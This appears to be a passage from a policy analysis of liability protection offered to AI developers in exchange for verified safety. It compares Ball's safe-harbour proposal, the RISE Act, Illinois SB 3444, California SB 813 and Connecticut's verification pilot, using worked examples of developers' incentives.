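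None of these changes would make a tax credit a good way to reward test scores. Companies file tax returns months after the end of the year, and by then a leading AI developer may have replaced its models several times. A government buyer can test the new version before renewing the contract.

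## Liability relief in exchange for verified safety

Protection from lawsuits could be worth much more to the leading developers than government contracts or tax credits. The riskier developer in the earlier example has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, so immunity would be worth up to $10 billion a year to it if it could otherwise pay the damages in full. Immunity would cost the government almost nothing, but the people harmed would bear the cost because they would recover less money or none.

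### Grades of protection

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A legislature can give developers with a safety certificate varying degrees of protection from such claims. With full immunity, the victim recovers nothing even if the developer was careless. An affirmative defence has much the same effect, except that the developer has to prove it held the certificate. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified developer took due care until the victim produces evidence that it didn't. The weakest protection only makes the certificate admissible as evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

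Ball's safe harbour would give certified developers almost full immunity, but only from tort claims (private suits over wrongs such as injury or property damage) that arise when someone else misuses a model. If a fraudster used a certified model to rob pensioners, the victims couldn't sue the developer, though they could if the model escaped from the developer's test environment and robbed them. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply in full, and a developer would lose the safe harbour by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

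The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis known as the RISE Act, would require only disclosure. A developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations, and a specification of how the product is meant to behave. It would also have to tell professional users about known failures. In return, the developer would be immune from liability for errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used the product to serve a client, unless the developer had been reckless or worse.

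A doctor could use this information to decide when not to trust the product. But the developer could disclose a flaw and leave it unfixed. Discovering a serious new flaw would also require it to update its documents within 30 days, which gives it little reason to look for one. And its model card would only have to be as rigorous as those of other companies in its industry, even if those contained little detail.

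The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land (2026) gives the threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability at nearly the same thresholds.

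OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 3444 in April 2026. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's safe harbour. Experts had already told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. It seems to have stalled in the Senate's AI and Social Media committee, which received it on 18 February (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, its compulsory audit law, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

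California and Connecticut did pass laws in 2026 that connect verification to lawsuits, but they give developers much less.

| Design | What earns protection | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal (2025) | Certification with yearly audits | Immunity from tort claims over misuse by others |
| RISE Act (2025 bill) | Published documents, kept up to date | Immunity for errors in professional use |
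| Illinois SB 3444 (2026 bill) | A published protocol and report | Immunity for critical harms |
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Certification by a private body | Affirmative defence against injury and damage claims |
| California SB 813, as enacted in 2026 | An audit to a recognised standard | The audit counts as relevant evidence |
| Connecticut's pilot (enacted in 2026) | Verification against approved metrics | Verification is admissible in private injury and damage suits |

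### A precaution that the test does not measure

Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. Closer monitoring of how customers use it would cost $6 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. The monitoring prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth the money. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes will buy it.

Now suppose the developer is immune from liability because it earned a certificate through a test of how often its model refuses harmful requests. Monitoring has no effect on the test result or on what the developer pays in damages, so the developer won't buy it. The developer saves $6 million, and the public bears an extra $10 million of expected harm.

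Weaker protection has effects in between. The table assumes that a certified developer expects to pay 90% of the damages if its certificate is only evidence, and 50% if it creates a presumption. These shares are invented. The total cost is the expected damages, plus the $6 million if the developer buys the monitoring.

| Effect of the certificate | Damages avoided by monitoring | Buys monitoring? | Developer's total cost | Value of the certificate |
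|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, full liability | $10 million | Yes | $16 million | – |
| Admissible evidence | $9 million | Yes | $15 million | $1 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | $5 million | No | $10 million | $6 million |
| Full immunity | $0 | No | $0 | $16 million |

The last column shows the most that a developer would pay for the certificate. With full immunity, it would spend up to $16 million to pass the test, whether by making the model safer or by training it on similar questions. If the certificate only counts as evidence, the developer would spend at most $1 million on gaming the test. But an honest audit might cost more than that, in which case the developer wouldn't apply.

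The table probably understates how well a presumption preserves the incentive to take precautions, because it applies the same share of damages whether or not the developer monitors its customers. In practice, a victim's lawyer could find out that the developer had rejected a cheap precaution and use this to overcome the presumption. Suppose victims win 60% of the time against a developer that skipped the monitoring and 20% of the time against one that bought it. Skipping it would cost the developer 2% × 60% × $1 billion = $12 million in expected damages. Buying it would cost $6 million, plus expected damages of 1% × 20% × $1 billion = $2 million, for a total of $8 million, so the developer would buy it. A presumption can therefore preserve the incentive to take precautions that a court is likely to learn about and consider reasonable, while immunity can't, because the court never considers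 the precautions.

Immunity does less damage if the certificate covers the right precautions. If the verifier required monitoring, the developer would pay $6 million for it to avoid $16 million in costs. Full liability can also fail to get a developer to monitor, since one with only $500 million to lose would save just $5 million by doing so, less than the $6 million price. So the case for immunity depends largely on how many of the important precautions the verifier checks, and most current benchmarks test only for known problems.

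Ball suggests a variation that would help here, giving developers full protection only for harms below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the limit, they would get a presumption or nothing. With no protection above the limit, the developer in the example would still buy the monitoring but would no longer have to worry about smaller lawsuits over misuse. As Ball notes, though, someone would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit. SB 3444 did the reverse and protected developers only from the largest claims.

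### The case for certainty

Ball accepts that tort law is useful when people and businesses use AI, but thinks it is a poor way to govern the development of the most advanced models. Without legislation, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first standards, based on whichever cases reached them. Most tort cases are settled or dismissed, so few would produce a precedent that developers could follow. Juries also award very different sums for similar harms. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month in its race with China.

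Plaintiffs also tend to sue the defendant with the most money, who may not be the one most to blame. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a company used Manus in a way that harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target. Developers that let anyone download and modify their models can never control misuse as well as a company that keeps its model on its own servers, so a court might always find that those developers could have done more.

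Part of the argument is an analogy with phone and electricity companies, which generally aren't liable when customers misuse their services. The analogy is limited because a phone company has little control over what callers say, while an AI developer decides which requests its model will help with. Ball also points out that the government regulates many of these industries heavily. Under the proposed safe harbour, oversight of AI developers would be voluntary.

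Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine programme pays the people it prevents from suing, and the proposed safe harbour includes no such fund. Victims could still sue whoever misused the model, but that person may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The comparison therefore supports a compensation fund more than it supports immunity alone.

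A presumption offers much less certainty than immunity, because the case can still go to trial and a jury can decide what reasonable care required. Ball expects that some developers would not take part if they got only a presumption.

### How California's defence disappeared

California's SB 813 began as a bill to give certified developers nearly complete protection. In the March 2025 version, private bodies designated by the attorney general would certify AI models and applications, and certification would be an affirmative defence against claims for injury and property damage. Ball's organisation, Fathom, sponsored the bill, but the bill's protection was broader than in Ball's proposal. It covered harm that the model caused without anyone misusing it, extended to companies that used a certified product, and would be forfeited only for intentional misconduct.

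The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes this version of the bill and raises several objections. In one example, a company buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer. The analysis adds that companies would have a reason not to investigate a certified product, because what they learned could make later harm look intentional. Certified developers would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required, which is the problem in the monitoring example. The certifying bodies might also lower their standards to win clients, and Fathom itself hoped to become a certifying body.

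The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that developers didn't need a special defence. If a private body set good standards, a developer could already tell the court that it had followed them. If the standards were poor, following them should not defeat a victim's claim. On this view, a shield changes the outcome mainly when the standards are too low. Ball could reply that a shield also helps when the standards are good and a jury gets the case wrong. Neither side has evidence on which of these would happen more often with AI.

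In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that would cover only developers. A victim could overcome it with contrary evidence that the court accepted. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. A Senate floor analysis from that month does not list it among the bill's provisions, although an outdated cost estimate in the same document still mentions it.

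The committee's objections explain why McNerney gave up the full defence. Neither the floor analysis nor the later Assembly analysis explains why the presumption was dropped too, but it may have had too few supporters. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, had opposed the bill even when it offered nearly complete immunity, objecting to its vague criteria and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Consumer groups had opposed it because of the immunity, which was therefore losing the bill support without winning over the main trade associations. By July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection no longer listed the consumer attorneys as opponents, and several child-safety and AI-safety groups had joined the supporters.

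The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone audited it to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The consumer attorneys had said courts would do much the same anyway. The clause refers to the fact of an audit, not its result, so a victim's lawyer could perhaps use an unfavourable one. A developer is not liable merely because it failed to follow a standard. A developer that chooses to hire an IVO can pay the market rate, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

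TechNet complained in January that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The criticism is fair, although TechNet had also opposed the earlier version, which had a very large incentive. A developer that hires an IVO under the enacted law gains a little help in court, some public trust and perhaps an advantage with government buyers.

### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as House Bill 5222, creates a voluntary pilot that comes closer than California's law to rewarding measured safety. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs. The pilot takes effect on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031. The department must run it "within available appropriations", so the act guarantees no new money.

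An applicant has to say which harms it aims to prevent and what level of each risk is acceptable. It then proposes metrics, a target for each, the data behind the targets and a way to keep checking that verified models meet them. For example, an applicant concerned with self-harm among teenagers might propose that a chatbot give a harmful reply in no more than 0.1% of test conversations. The IVOs propose the standards and the state decides whether to approve them, although Fathom, which welcomed the law, describes the IVOs as checking products against "safety standards set by the state".

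This arrangement could produce better tests than a legislature would write, but it also lets an applicant propose an easy target. An IVO that allowed harmful replies in 1% of conversations would probably attract more developers than one that allowed 0.1%, and the department would need enough expertise to judge which target was reasonable. The department can later remove an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The act does not specify whether the IVO's other clients would then lose their verification, whereas under Ball's proposal they would lose their protection.

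#### What verification is worth in court

A developer can use its verification as evidence only in private suits over injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only if the harm is within the scope the state approved. The verification for self-harm in the example would not help in a case about a cyberattack. The attorney general and state agencies can still take action against a verified developer, but the developer cannot use its verification in those cases. The act does not tell juries how much weight to give the evidence in private suits, and it creates no presumption in the developer's favour.

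A developer loses the benefit if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The last condition is especially useful because it gives the developer a reason to fix problems that testing finds. However, the exception is awkwardly worded. The act says that the evidence rule "shall not apply" to such a developer, but that rule contains both the permission to use the evidence in private suits and the ban on using it against the state. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) interprets the exception as making the evidence inadmissible, which is probably what legislators intended.

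Each IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model, and suspending its verification if necessary, when the developer materially changes its training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it. Leading developers release new models so often that IVOs would be reassessing models almost constantly.

Liability protection for verified safety may be worth very little, because courts often consider evidence of good practice anyway. Its low value limits the harm if the safety metrics turn out to be poor. But developers may decide that the protection doesn't justify the cost of taking part or the public scrutiny, since the act requires their participation to be transparent to the public.

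#### What the evaluation can find out

The department has to evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, and the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut has to report to the legislature by 31 January 2029. That is only 16 months after the pilot takes effect. Before a jury could hear about a verification, the department would have to choose IVOs, the IVOs would have to find clients and test their models, and someone would have to be harmed, sue and reach trial. The evaluation will probably come too early to show whether the evidence rule affects verdicts or makes developers more careful.

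The institute can still find out how many developers took part and whether their models met the targets, both of which the act suggests as criteria. Good results among participants would not prove much on their own, because the developers most likely to volunteer are those that already expect to pass. OSHA's voluntary programme had the same weakness. The institute could get more useful evidence by having the IVOs test each model when its developer applies and again a year later, and run the same tests on similar models from developers that stayed out.
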